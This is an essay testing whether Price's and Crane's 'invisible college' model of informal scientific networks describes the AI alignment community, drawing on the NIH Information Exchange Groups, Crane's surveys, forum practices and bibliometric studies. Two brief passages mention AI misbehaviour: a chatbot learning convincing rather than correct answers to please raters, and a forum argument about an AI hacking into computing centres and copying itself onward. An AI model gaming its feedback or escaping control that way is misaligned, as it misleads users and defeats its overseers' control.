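# Invisible Colleges and Informal Scientific Networks as a Model of the AI Alignment Community

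## How Price and Crane described informal groups in science

An invisible college is a small group of researchers at different institutions who keep in regular informal contact about a shared research area. They exchange drafts and letters, visit one another, and talk at meetings, so most of them know about a result months before a journal publishes it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the term this meaning in the early 1960s, and the sociologist Diana Crane tested the idea with surveys over the following decade. Both argued that such groups do much to make a research area grow.

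Price and Crane's model is more than fifty years old, and its evidence comes from biochemists, rural sociologists and mathematicians. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, also exchange much of their work outside journals, in forum posts, shared drafts and conversation. Whether the model describes alignment researchers depends on exactly what Price and Crane claimed and how good their evidence was.

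The name is much older. In letters of 1646 and 1647 the chemist Robert Boyle wrote of "our invisible college", a circle of natural philosophers who corresponded and met without a formal institution. Later writers identified this circle with the founders of the Royal Society of London, though historians now doubt that Boyle meant the same people.

### Price: too many papers to read

Price trained as a physicist and came to the history of science more or less by accident. While teaching mathematics in Singapore in the late 1940s, he took charge of the university's set of *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, and began reading it through. He stacked the volumes by date and noticed that the piles grew exponentially. Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996), all former students of his at Yale, tell this story in *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*. Yagi had found the same pattern in Japan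 before she met him. Nearly everything she plotted, such as science doctorates and membership of the physicists' society, doubled every 10 to 15 years.

Growth at that rate has odd consequences. One is that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive when Price was writing. Another is that it has to stop, since if the curve ran on for long enough every human being would be a scientist and the whole US budget would go on science. Price concluded that the curve must bend over into an S, which mathematicians call a logistic curve. If N is the number of papers or authors, r the early growth rate and K the ceiling, the logistic curve follows

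dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, and it falls to zero as N approaches K.

On the steep part of that curve, more papers appear every year than anyone can read. Price's 1963 book, *Little Science, Big Science*, describes how the leading people in a field cope by forming a group small enough for members to deal with each other personally, instead of trying to follow everyone through the journals. Merton and Garfield's *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* treats this limit on size as part of what Price meant by "invisible college". Harvey's (2012) glossary entry *Invisible college*, which quotes both Price and Crane at length, puts the limit at around a hundred people.

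Price wrote that members keep in touch by circulating preprints, which are finished papers that no journal has published yet, and "pre-preprints" about work still in progress. They also get themselves invited to centres where several other members work, stay briefly, move on to the next centre and then go home. Each group has its own circuit of institutions, research centres and summer schools, and over a few years every important member works with every other. In the passage that Harvey quotes, Price adds that members owe their allegiance to the group before the university that pays them, unless the university is a stop on the circuit.

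Members gain standing as well as information, because belonging to the group confers prestige and the approval of other members gives a scientist status. Price presented this arrangement mainly as an effective answer to a communication problem. But it also gives the people who confer prestige and decide who sees drafts some say over who can do up-to-date work.

A specialty is everyone who works on a given research area, whether or not they are in contact. An invisible college is a much smaller group within it whose members are in contact with each other. A newcomer can enter a specialty by publishing on its problems, but needs to know people to enter the college. The number of people in a field therefore doesn't show whether it contains an invisible college. A field of five thousand people could contain one, several or none.

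Price used citations as evidence, reasoning that they show who builds on whom. He found that in basic science, about half of the references in each new batch of papers go to a small network of other papers, while the other half look like random picks from the existing literature. According to Yagi and colleagues, he came to see this through a seminar project by Beaver, who had arranged several hundred papers on one topic by date on a large triangular grid and marked a cross wherever a later paper cited an earlier one. Price held the sheet level with his eyes, squinted along the diagonal and announced that he could see the research front, the band where recent papers cite other recent papers. He then had Beaver calculate the density of crosses along each line parallel to the diagonal.

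The research front had formed around N-rays, a form of radiation that physicists reported at the start of the twentieth century but that does not exist. Close attention to each other's work is therefore no sign that a group is right, and Price could not have used his measures to tell whether what a group studied was real.

### The Information Exchange Groups

Citations show who read whom, but they reveal little about the drafts and letters that Price's account mostly covers. An experiment at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came closer to showing informal exchange directly, because it routed that exchange through one office that kept count.

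Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old NIH administrator, devised the scheme in January 1961 with the biochemists David Green and Philip Handler. Each Information Exchange Group (IEG) served one narrow research area. A member posted a document, called a memo, to the NIH, which copied it photographically, without review or editing, and mailed it free to every other member. A memo could be a draft paper, a comment on another memo, a request for information or a complaint. Members had to be active in the area, and the chairman, usually one of its leading figures, decided whom to admit. Members also promised to treat each memo as a personal communication from a colleague and to give due credit if a question of priority came up. *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971), a report for the US Air Force's research office, gives the fullest account of the scheme. *The prehistory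 of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) later told its history from surviving letters.

Some of the best-connected people in biology at first refused to join Albritton's mailing list. Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, replied that his field already had far too much careless and rapid communication. He had spent much of the previous six years sending his own unpublished papers round a private network, the RNA Tie Club. Sydney Brenner declined in 1963, saying that existing informal contacts were enough. These refusals fit Price's picture rather well, because Crick and Brenner already had an invisible college and a mailing list could add little of use to it. Green thought the benefit lay in keeping researchers outside the United States, some of them in communist countries, as well informed as their North American colleagues. Crick later softened, and by October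 1965 he was proposing members for a group on nucleic acids and the genetic code, though he warned Albritton against sending multiple copies of everything to his laboratory.

Group 1 worked on oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn food into usable chemical energy. It began with 32 members and had 224 by the end of its third year and 386 within four years. It circulated 14 memos in the first year and 143 in the third. Green described the scheme in *Science* in January 1964, and six more groups followed. By the time the experiment closed on 1 February 1967, the seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. Cobb gives these totals for the end of 1965, but Heenan and Weeks date their membership table to February 1967 and put the membership in October 1965 at about 1,800.

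| Group and research area | Members, 1 February 1967 | Doubling time of membership (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oxidative phosphorylation | 735 | 15.9 |
| 2. Hemostasis (how bleeding stops) | 127 | 12.8 |
| 3. Computer simulation of biological systems | 171 | 15.7 |
| 4. Molecular basis of muscle contraction | 297 | 16.7 |
| 5. Immunopathology | 611 | 9.4 |
| 6. Interferon | 250 | 19.6 |
| 7. Nucleic acids and the genetic code | 1,472 | 8.8 |

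All seven groups ended up above Price's limit of about a hundred members, and Group 7, with 1,472, was almost fifteen times that size. A list of that many people who mostly do not know each other is closer to a mailing list for a specialty. It may contain one or more invisible colleges in Price's sense, but it is not one itself. The members' reading habits are further evidence of this. Group 7 received about 15 memos a week, and its members read no further than the title, abstract or summary for 67% of them. Across all groups, members estimated that they read about 20% of memos completely and another 20% in large part.

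Journal editors ended the scheme. The American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, passed a resolution against the immunopathology group at a meeting in April 1966, by 56 votes to 39. *Nature* published editorials attacking the groups that summer. In September, editors of leading biochemical journals (13 journals, by Cobb's count) met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had circulated as a memo. After that, scientists who needed journal papers for their careers could hardly keep sending memos, and in November the NIH announced that it would close the groups.

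The NIH gave different reasons. It said that the experiment had shown the idea was workable and that the groups had grown as large as its facilities could handle. These reasons had some merit, since the projected cost had passed $400,000 a year and some memos took two months to go out. Green believed that the editors feared for the status of their journals. The timing supports Green, since the announcement came about two months after Vienna, although the cost would probably have forced some change before long. Most of the editors who belonged to the groups had not expected the closure either. When Albritton asked 39 of them in January 1966, the majority thought that the groups were no problem for journals. Only the interferon group carried on, after 93% of its members voted to, and it kept circulating papers until at least the late 1970s.

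The episode shows that an informal channel can depend on a formal one. Members used the memos to communicate quickly, but they relied on journals for credit. Because the editors controlled that credit, they could shut down the exchange even though they had no authority over it.

### What the members gained

As the scheme closed, the NIH sent every member a questionnaire. Its best-known result, which Cobb repeats, is that 94% said a memo had improved a research decision. The figure is accurate, but only for those who answered that question. Heenan and Weeks went back to the returned forms and found that only 1,077 members, or 29%, had sent usable ones. Of these, 483 answered the question about research decisions, and 456 cited a memo that had helped, which is about 12% of all members.

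The question asked for memo numbers and details of each incident, so someone with no helpful memo to report had good reason to skip it. Heenan and Weeks also complain that it made no allowance for a negative response. The NIH argued instead that a question requiring so much recall must understate the benefit. These forms can't prove either side right. Still, 456 scientists cited 1,021 separate instances, which is more than politeness would explain. In 534 of those instances a memo had suggested a new lead sooner, and in 342 it had saved somebody from unnecessarily repeating work. Eight people cited a memo that had influenced a decision for the worse.

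The memos carried information before it appeared in print. When asked how much earlier they received it, 5% of respondents said more than a year, 32% said six to twelve months, 31% three to six months and 29% one to three months. The most common answer was one to three months in Group 7, the largest group, and six to twelve months in each of the other six. The questionnaire does not explain the difference.

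Albritton wanted members to argue with one another as well as share papers faster, and the cover of every memo carried the slogan "continuing international congress by mail". Members mostly did not argue. About 90% of the memos in Group 1 were drafts of papers that journals later printed, and Cobb found no evidence that the groups led to more debate. In an August 1965 survey of the interferon group, 57% of the 120 members who replied said that the exchange had given them new leads earlier than journals would have. Only 15 people, about 12%, said that it had helped authors get valuable comments on a manuscript before publication.

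The mailing list worked well for circulating finished drafts but poorly for conversation. Perhaps people were less willing to try out a half-formed objection in front of several hundred colleagues than in a letter to one of them. The arguments may have continued as before in letters, laboratories and hotel bars, where the NIH could not count them. If so, the groups reproduced the circulation of drafts that Price described but not the personal contact that he thought made invisible colleges work.

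### A core inside the mailing list

Price and Beaver used Group 1 to look for a college inside the larger membership. Their study, *Collaboration in an Invisible College*, appeared in *American Psychologist* in November 1966 and covered 533 memos by 555 authors. They counted two people as collaborators if both names were on the same memo. This let them count each author's memos and collaborators and see which authors formed clusters.

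They found a small core of very productive authors, who also tended to have the most collaborators. A large floating population surrounded this core. These people typically co-wrote a memo or two with more established authors and then did not appear again.

The pattern has since turned up in many fields, but it is easy to overinterpret. Any laboratory that lists its students and assistants on its papers will produce a few permanent names and many temporary ones, whether or not its head is in contact with other laboratories. A record of only a few years also mixes people who left the area with people who had just arrived. Joint authorship is a narrow test of contact, since it misses people who read and discussed a colleague's draft but never wrote with them. Price and Beaver had shown that the group had a core, but not that its members were in regular touch with each other, as they would have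 to be for the group to count as a college.

### Crane's surveys

Crane set out to fill that gap by asking scientists directly. In *How Scientists Communicate* (Crane, 1989), a short look back at her own book, she recalls that Price encouraged this kind of work by gathering a few researchers in his office at Yale, including her, Susan Crawford, Nicholas Mullins and Gerald Zaltman. They began with the basic question of whether scientists in the same area communicated about their research and formed real social groups, or just read each other's papers without any personal contact.

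Crane's first case was a rural sociology specialty with 221 authors that studied how farmers take up new techniques. She sent them questionnaires asking whom they had dealings with and who had influenced them. She counted informal communication about research, collaboration, thesis supervision, and intellectual influence as ties. Respondents could also name people who had never published in the area.

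A list of who named whom shows only direct ties. To find indirect ones, Crane used a method from the sociologist James Coleman. It starts with a table, A, that has a row and a column for every researcher. The entry in row i, column j is 1 if researcher i named researcher j, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives A², where the entry in row i, column j is the number of people whom i named and who named j. Each of these people provides a two-step route from i to j. A³ gives the number of three-step routes, and so on. Adding the tables together shows everyone a researcher reaches through any chain of contacts. For example, if a newcomer named only a thesis supervisor, and the supervisor named three of the leading people in the area, the newcomer would look almost isolated in A, but A² would link the newcomer to all three.

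Crane then sorted the researchers by how much they had published in the area and whether they were still working on it. The numbers are in *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog summary of the paper that she published in 1969:

- 8 high producers, with more than ten papers, all still active in the area
- 11 medium producers, with four to ten papers
- 33 aspirants, with fewer than four papers and still active
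- 9 defectors, who had written four to ten papers and moved on
- 86 transients, who had written fewer than four and moved on

These add up to 147, presumably the authors who answered. Well over half were transients, much like the floating population in Price and Beaver's memos, and about 5% were high producers.

The high producers had close ties with one another, and members of the other groups named them often enough to place them at the center of the network. Many people in the area had also written papers with them or studied under them. Crane reports in the abstract of the same paper that a tie to one or more of these scientists drew less productive colleagues into a large network of influence and communication. From here on, "core" means the few productive, well-connected researchers through whom most of a specialty's informal contact runs.

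Crane compared the result to a "social circle", a term she took from the sociologist Charles Kadushin. A circle has no membership list or officers. People belong to it because they share an interest. Each member knows only a few of the others, and members often influence each other through intermediaries.

Respondents named outsiders about as often as people inside the area, in a ratio of 51 to 49. But their choices of outsiders were spread across many people, and only one outsider was named more than ten times. Although the area was open to outsiders, no outside group could steer it as its own core could.

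For her 1972 book, *Invisible Colleges*, Crane also studied 102 mathematicians who worked on finite groups, the algebra of symmetries with a finite number of elements. This specialty has little in common with research on the habits of farmers, but in both, a small share of the researchers produced a large share of the papers and new ideas. The comparison suggests that the structure doesn't depend on a particular subject, although two specialties are a small sample. Crane didn't think that every field has such a circle at all times, and she allowed that in some it may never form.

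Crane's book defines an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within ...", in the words that Harvey quotes. In her account, a specialty has two layers. The lower layer consists of separate groups of collaborators, often a leading researcher with present and former students. The upper layer, the invisible college, is the network of productive scientists that links those groups. Most people are connected to the rest of the field through the leader of their own group. This is a narrower idea than Price's, whose college could have a hundred members, compared with Crane's eight high producers.

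### Colleges and schools

Ties to outsiders were central to Crane's argument about why colleges are good for science, because a college's leaders use them to bring in ideas from neighbouring areas. She contrasted the college with what she called a school, a group whose members accept a leader's system of ideas uncritically and reject outside influence. A school may found its own journal, which lets it avoid referees from other areas. Drawing on work by the psychologist David Krantz, she thought the followers of B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour as a product of reward and punishment, had some characteristics of a school. She compared schools in general to religious sects that expel members for unorthodox views.

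Harvey quotes Crane as saying that some degree of closure is necessary for knowledge to accumulate. People have to hear certain ideas often enough to keep working on the same problems, and a stable core repeats those ideas. The group's ability to take in knowledge from other areas keeps it from becoming dogmatic. The difference between a college and a school is therefore one of degree, and Crane gave no figure for where one becomes the other. The even split among the rural sociologists is the nearest thing to a benchmark, but it comes from one survey of one field.

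### Four stages of growth

Crane then linked this social structure to the S-shaped curve Price had found for science as a whole. From the historian of science Thomas Kuhn she borrowed the idea of a paradigm, a piece of work so convincing that other scientists model their own on it. In her account, a research area goes through four stages.

In stage one the paradigm appears. A few interesting results suggest a new line of work and attract some newcomers, but the people involved have little or no social organisation. Much of the original thinking happens at this stage. In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane-Hervé (Diana Crane) and Lécuyer (1969) examined twenty-five years of publications in one problem area of sociology. About a third of the area's innovations dated from its early period, when only 5% of its eventual authors had published in it.

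In stage two, which Kuhn called normal science, researchers work out the consequences of the paradigm. They form groups of collaborators, and the leaders of these groups form the invisible college. The leaders set priorities, train students and recruit colleagues, and some recruits then recruit others. The number of people entering each year therefore rises with the number already there, which makes growth exponential.

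By stage three, researchers have solved the major problems, and results that do not fit the paradigm begin to appear. Researchers specialise more narrowly and disagree more. Fewer newcomers see a chance to contribute, so growth slows.

In stage four, the area has either run out of interesting problems or fallen into a crisis over its basic ideas. Membership declines, and some people leave for other areas, perhaps one that is just entering stage one.

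If researchers in an area have little personal contact, nobody is recruiting, and newcomers arrive independently at a roughly constant rate. Crane therefore expected such areas to grow linearly and areas with a college to follow the S-shaped curve. Critics soon objected that straight lines or simple exponentials fitted many of her graphs just as well.

A harder problem is that Crane asked about personal ties only once, although she could date the publications and so draw a growth curve over many years. Nobody had watched the college form in stage two or break up later, so its place in the sequence is an inference. The growth could also have caused the ties, since a growing field gives its leaders more students to train and more reason to write to each other. In 1989 Crane called the model "in a sense, highly speculative", an attempt to guess the general features of scientific growth from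 very limited data at a single point in time, though she also thought that later studies had mostly borne it out.

### What the model predicts

If an invisible college is at work in a research area, Price's and Crane's accounts lead one to expect the following.

- The area has a small connected core. A few researchers write a large share of the papers and are in touch with one another, and most other people are linked to the field through them. Many of the rest contribute once or twice and leave.
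- Informal channels run ahead of print. People with the right contacts see results months before publication, and people without them have to wait.
- Members have many ties to outsiders. Among the rural sociologists these made up about half of all ties. A group that has very few, and that judges its own work, looks more like a school.
- Growth speeds up and then levels off. A field that adds about the same number of people every year would count against the model, and one that is still speeding up has not yet tested the second half of the curve.

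## The case that the alignment community is an invisible college

Getting an AI system to do what people intend is hard partly because modern systems learn their behaviour from data and feedback rather than following written rules, and may learn something slightly different from what their makers wanted. For example, a chatbot rewarded for answers that human raters like may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. Some alignment researchers test existing models for such faults, some try to work out what happens inside the models, and others work on theory for systems that nobody has built yet.

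For a long time there were very few alignment researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2000. The timeline *A genealogy of AI safety* dates MIRI's founding to 2005, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford. Only nine of the timeline's 323 events are from the years up to 2013.

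Much of the early discussion took place by email. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment community, a former MIRI research associate recalls joining hoping to do mathematics and finding emails about saving the world, perhaps several a day for months. The associate tried hard to follow them, felt overwhelmed and left the programme later that year. Members of the Information Exchange Groups had coped with a similar volume of mail by reading only the abstracts.

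Universities and companies joined the field in the 2010s. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, and people with the same interests found jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI. The nonprofit Redwood Research and the company Anthropic followed in 2021, and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, in 2023. The timeline records 24 new organisations in 2024 alone, although it covers recent events more thoroughly than old ones. That year, the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy. Because the field's two oldest institutions no longer do technical research, any continuity the field has must now come from its people and writings.

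*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the field as one "epistemic community" whose members work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and share values and ways of producing knowledge. This meets the part of the definition of an invisible college that requires members at different institutions. But people can share values without exchanging drafts, so the comparison with Price's invisible colleges depends on what alignment researchers send each other and where they meet.

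### Drafts

Alignment researchers circulate Google Docs, much as Price's scientists circulated preprints and "pre-preprints". In 2019 the independent researcher Wei Dai asked on LessWrong, a public discussion site where many of them write, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* Dai had noticed that the AI safety drafts he was invited to read often drew ten times as many comments as a typical public post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of the comments on these drafts were then lost because the author disagreed with them or had no room for them.

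The tenfold figure is one person's impression, but several people who replied said they also preferred to comment in private. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, thought that people worry less about being wrong when they know who is reading. Lukas Gloor said that a comment took him three to five times as long when he polished it for the public, and that this often put him off writing it at all. Oliver Habryka, the site's lead developer, added that a conversation is usually only about as collaborative as the two participants who trust each other least will allow. A large audience therefore tends to make a discussion less collaborative.

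A commenter called Thrasymachus gave the fullest defence of the practice, arguing that authors who pick their readers can choose the best critics, and that those critics take more trouble because they expect the author to engage with their comments. They also catch mistakes before the work is public. Thrasymachus considered this a sensible division of labour, in which a small network refines early work and the author then publishes something worth a stranger's time.

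Thrasymachus admitted that some people who would benefit from such a network might never join one, but thought that members could watch for good public comments and invite whoever wrote them. Dai replied that this made him nervous, because one bad comment might mean no more invitations. He had seen two or so important drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had felt the same, though not strongly. Access to private drafts therefore gives people standing as well as information, as Price said membership of a college does, and even a well-known contributor can be unsure of getting it.

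Occasionally the private stage becomes public. Ngo set out his side of a long debate with Yudkowsky in a Google Doc in September 2021, and the published version, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, includes the comments on the doc. Readers can see people objecting to particular lines of an unfinished argument, the kind of exchange that the NIH's mailing list never attracted.

### Forums in place of letters

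Alignment researchers do much of their correspondence in forum posts. The Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for theoretical work, opened in about 2015, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Arnold announced its successor in July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, arguing that some of the research community's needs called for a "semi-private forum". Habryka (2018) announced the full launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* and said that one core aim was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical research.

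The new forum started with between 50 and 100 members. Anyone could read it, but only members could post directly. The developers chose to keep the membership small, so its closeness to Price's limit of about a hundred doesn't show that such groups naturally stop growing at that size.

People used the site for unfinished thoughts as well as finished essays. The *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) invited "very early stage ideas" and small questions. One participant proposed that AI capabilities might jump once a system could hack into a computing centre, copy itself there and repeat the process on better-defended ones. The participant asked whether anyone had seen the argument before, a question that a scientist in the 1960s would have put in a letter to a colleague.

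Unlike a letter or an NIH memo, a forum post is available to everyone at once. A student with no contacts can read it on the same day as the head of a laboratory. So although the forum can share informal work months before journals publish it, members don't see posts any earlier than outsiders. If well-connected alignment researchers do hear of results early, as Price's model predicts, they must hear of them through drafts and conversation.

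One reason for avoiding formal publication is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. In a 2023 post that Transformer quotes, the AI professor David Krueger listed three reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is nearly the reason Sydney Brenner gave in 1963 for staying off the NIH's mailing list. The other two, that they didn't know how to write such papers and were too busy, don't suggest an invisible college.

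### Meetings and places

There is less evidence about meetings. The best-documented early one is a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which produced an open letter. It also helped bring in the field's first large donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares of MIRI later called it a turning point. But Price had in mind a regular circuit of meetings, not a single large conference. Alignment researchers hold invitation-only workshops and retreats that might be closer to such a circuit, but these events leave few public records, so it is hard to tell whether the same people keep attending.

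Price's scientists had to travel a circuit of places to spend a few weeks near each other. For the alignment community, that circuit has shrunk to a few neighbourhoods. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in "the same handful of buildings" in a few cities, with most of the field in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who works in Berkeley can walk to lunch with others in the field, and San Francisco is 13 miles away.

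People also move around this circuit by changing jobs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A project at his nonprofit became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at those companies. Careers like these give people contacts at several institutions. Still, this is a journalist's description rather than a count, and people who share a building do not necessarily read each other's work.

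### What Kirchner and colleagues counted

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect everything the community had written. They took posts from the Alignment Forum and extended an existing bibliography of papers with items from two other lists, a newsletter and their own searches. They also gathered blogs, reports, books, wikis and transcripts of talks.

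The result was about 6,060 items of alignment writing. Only 707 were preprints on arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers appear first, and another 372 were full-length manuscripts from elsewhere. The remaining 82% were informal, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal sites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts and 420 newsletter summaries. This count exaggerates the informal share, since a wiki entry may be only a few paragraphs long and a newsletter summary describes somebody else's paper. Even so, anyone who read only papers in 2022 would have missed a lot of the writing on alignment.

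To find subfields, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn the title and opening of each forum post or preprint into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters and admit that the choice was partly subjective. They chose a name for each cluster by looking at who wrote most in it, then checked the name against the cluster's most common words.

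| Subfield | Articles | Most prolific authors | Top five authors' share (at most) | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (basic concepts and theory) | 988 | Armstrong 154, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94 | 45% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment (working out human preferences) | 670 | Armstrong 54, Byrnes 32, Christiano 29 | 25% | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | Steinhardt 20, Hendrycks 17, Hubinger 14 | 13% | arXiv |
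| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | Levine 55, Abbeel 34, Dragan 29 | 29% | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo 21, Dafoe 19, Worley 11 | 18% | Alignment Forum |

The shares come from adding up the article counts of the five most prolific authors in each subfield. They are upper limits, because an article by two of the five counts twice.

Across the whole collection, most authors had written fewer than five articles and six had written more than 60. Price and Beaver also found a few permanent names and a large floating population, but here the subfields differ. In alignment foundations, five people wrote up to 45% of the articles, mostly as forum posts. In tool alignment, the top five wrote at most 13%, and most of the work appeared as preprints, as it does in the rest of machine learning. If there was an invisible college in 2022, its most likely members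 are the theorists on the Alignment Forum. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the most prolific authors in agent alignment, belong to the specialty because they published on relevant problems, but this doesn't show that they exchanged drafts with anyone on the forum.

Stuart Armstrong appears among the top five in four of the five subfields, and Christiano in two. This roughly fits Crane's model, in which an upper layer of productive people links separate groups. But Armstrong could have written on four subjects without talking to the other people working on them.

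Kirchner and colleagues also found that the number of articles published each year grew from fewer than 20 to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022. The number of preprints in their collection dropped sharply after 2019, so they suspected they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to find more, and with those added, the number of preprints grew about as fast as the number of forum posts. The table's low figure for tool alignment may therefore leave out some of the newest work.

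All this describes the field just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the mix of work has changed since then. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy, the part of the field that looked most like a college, falls from 67% of recorded events up to 2013 to 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical work with real models rises to about 60%. These are shares of what the author collected, so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction is clear enough.

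Later studies have mostly looked at co-authorship. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, covers 200 well-known papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that more than 95% of their authors belong to one connected network. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers a wider sample of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These papers are on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% had written only one of the papers. Some were presumably newcomers who will write more, but the proportion is even higher than Crane's proportion of transients.

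Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. This figure doesn't establish that they are more closed than Crane's rural sociologists, who had about half their ties with outsiders, because the two studies counted ties differently. Crane's respondents could name anybody, while Roytburg and Miller's data contain only people who had written on safety or ethics, so a tie to an economist or a chip designer wouldn't appear. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, and co-authorship doesn't show who read a draft. The later studies therefore measure the alignment community's formal output much better than Kirchner and colleagues did, but they don't measure its informal exchange.

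### Ideas that build up in people

People often complain that forum posts about alignment research rarely build on earlier posts. If researchers don't cite each other, their work may not accumulate, and the community may be just a lot of people thinking aloud.

Defenders of the college model can reply that citations between posts are the wrong measure of influence, because researchers remember ideas and laboratories build them into plans for their next experiments. Somebody who has spent a year hearing why an approach fails won't try it, and may not cite anything when choosing another. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, so this version is pieced together from parts.

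Thrasymachus supplies part of the case. If chosen readers correct a draft before it is published, the post contains their ideas but usually doesn't cite them. Dai noted in a comment that various people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's approach to alignment without writing down their criticisms. No citation count could have found those objections. Something similar probably happens inside companies, since a commenter on *PSA* points out that staff are likely to have relevant private information.

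*A genealogy of AI safety* adds to the case by arguing that research directions are more often absorbed into other work than abandoned. Its main example is reward modelling, which trains one model to predict which outputs people prefer and then uses those predictions to train another. The timeline's last separate event for reward modelling is in 2017, but the method became a standard way of training chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. A search of arXiv for work on it finds 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Someone who followed only the original label would wrongly conclude that the idea had been abandoned.

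Reward modelling shows that alignment ideas can accumulate, but not that they need an invisible college to do so, because it spread through published papers that other people could read and cite. The cases that do need one are those in which the knowledge was never published, which also makes them hard to check. A defender can always claim that the missing progress exists but was never written down.

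Knowledge that stays in people's heads is also of little use to anyone who never meets them. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that although MIRI was the central point for the whole field for a very long time, in some research areas nobody outside really knew what it had tried or why it had failed. That knowledge may have accumulated inside MIRI while everyone else repeated its mistakes. The same could happen today with a company's research plans.

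The defence is still plausible, and I find it hard to see how a field could cite hundreds of private documents. If it is right, then when an experienced researcher changes employer, the new team should start using methods, or avoiding dead ends, that it could not have learned about from published work. If teams instead started afresh with each new arrival, the ideas would not be building up in people either.

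### Would any research field look like this?

One objection is that none of these habits is special to alignment. Researchers in other fields also show drafts to friends, go to workshops and move to the cities where the jobs are. Machine learning relies on preprints, and Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter. If every field matches Price's description, we learn very little about alignment from the fact that it does too.

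Price and Crane's model makes quantitative predictions that could distinguish an invisible college from ordinary academic life, though some are more useful than others. Fast growth hardly distinguishes alignment from the rest of machine learning, which grew quickly in the same years. A handful of very productive authors doesn't help much either, since most fields have one. Better tests are how early people with contacts hear of results and whether the most productive researchers are in touch with each other across institutions.

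Both tests need another field for comparison. *What holds AI safety together?* proposes adding one, possibly another area of computer science or the design of blockchain systems. This would show whether alignment's co-authorship network is unusual, but it would still leave out the drafts.

Crane's method could show who reads alignment papers before release. Someone could ask the researchers behind a hundred recent alignment papers who had read each draft and how many weeks before release, then put the same questions to researchers in another part of machine learning of about the same size. If the same few dozen people read drafts across institutions in alignment and saw results months early, while laboratories in the other field mostly read their own drafts, the general habits of machine learning couldn't explain the difference. If the answers were similar in both fields, alignment researchers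 would be sharing drafts the way other machine learning researchers do.

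## The case that the community is too closed to outsiders

If the same few dozen people read each other's alignment drafts, the field depends on them to catch mistakes. Critics think this is a serious weakness because alignment researchers share so many funders, friends and assumptions that a few ideas dominate. They also say that people who already agree check the work, and that researchers reinvent methods other fields have had for years.

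The complaint bears on Price and Crane's model because Crane distinguished a college from a school by its ties to outsiders. These made up about half of all ties among the rural sociologists she studied. The communication researcher William Paisley described a group that "shuts the door" to outsiders. An alignment community that did this could still be a school in Crane's sense, even if its members shared drafts quickly.

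### Shared money and shared friends

US government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most of the nonprofits depend on private donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain from the complaint.

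The same circle of donors pays for much of the training, including MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. These donors also fund many of the nonprofits where MATS graduates might look for work. Personal ties overlap with the financial ones. Transformer doubts that there is a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company. Academics often marry each other too, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people in AI safety handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

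A newcomer who needs a mentor, then a grant, then a job may have to impress mostly the same people each time, and so has good reason to choose a topic those people already like. This pressure may narrow the community's ideas in a way that shared funding by itself does not.

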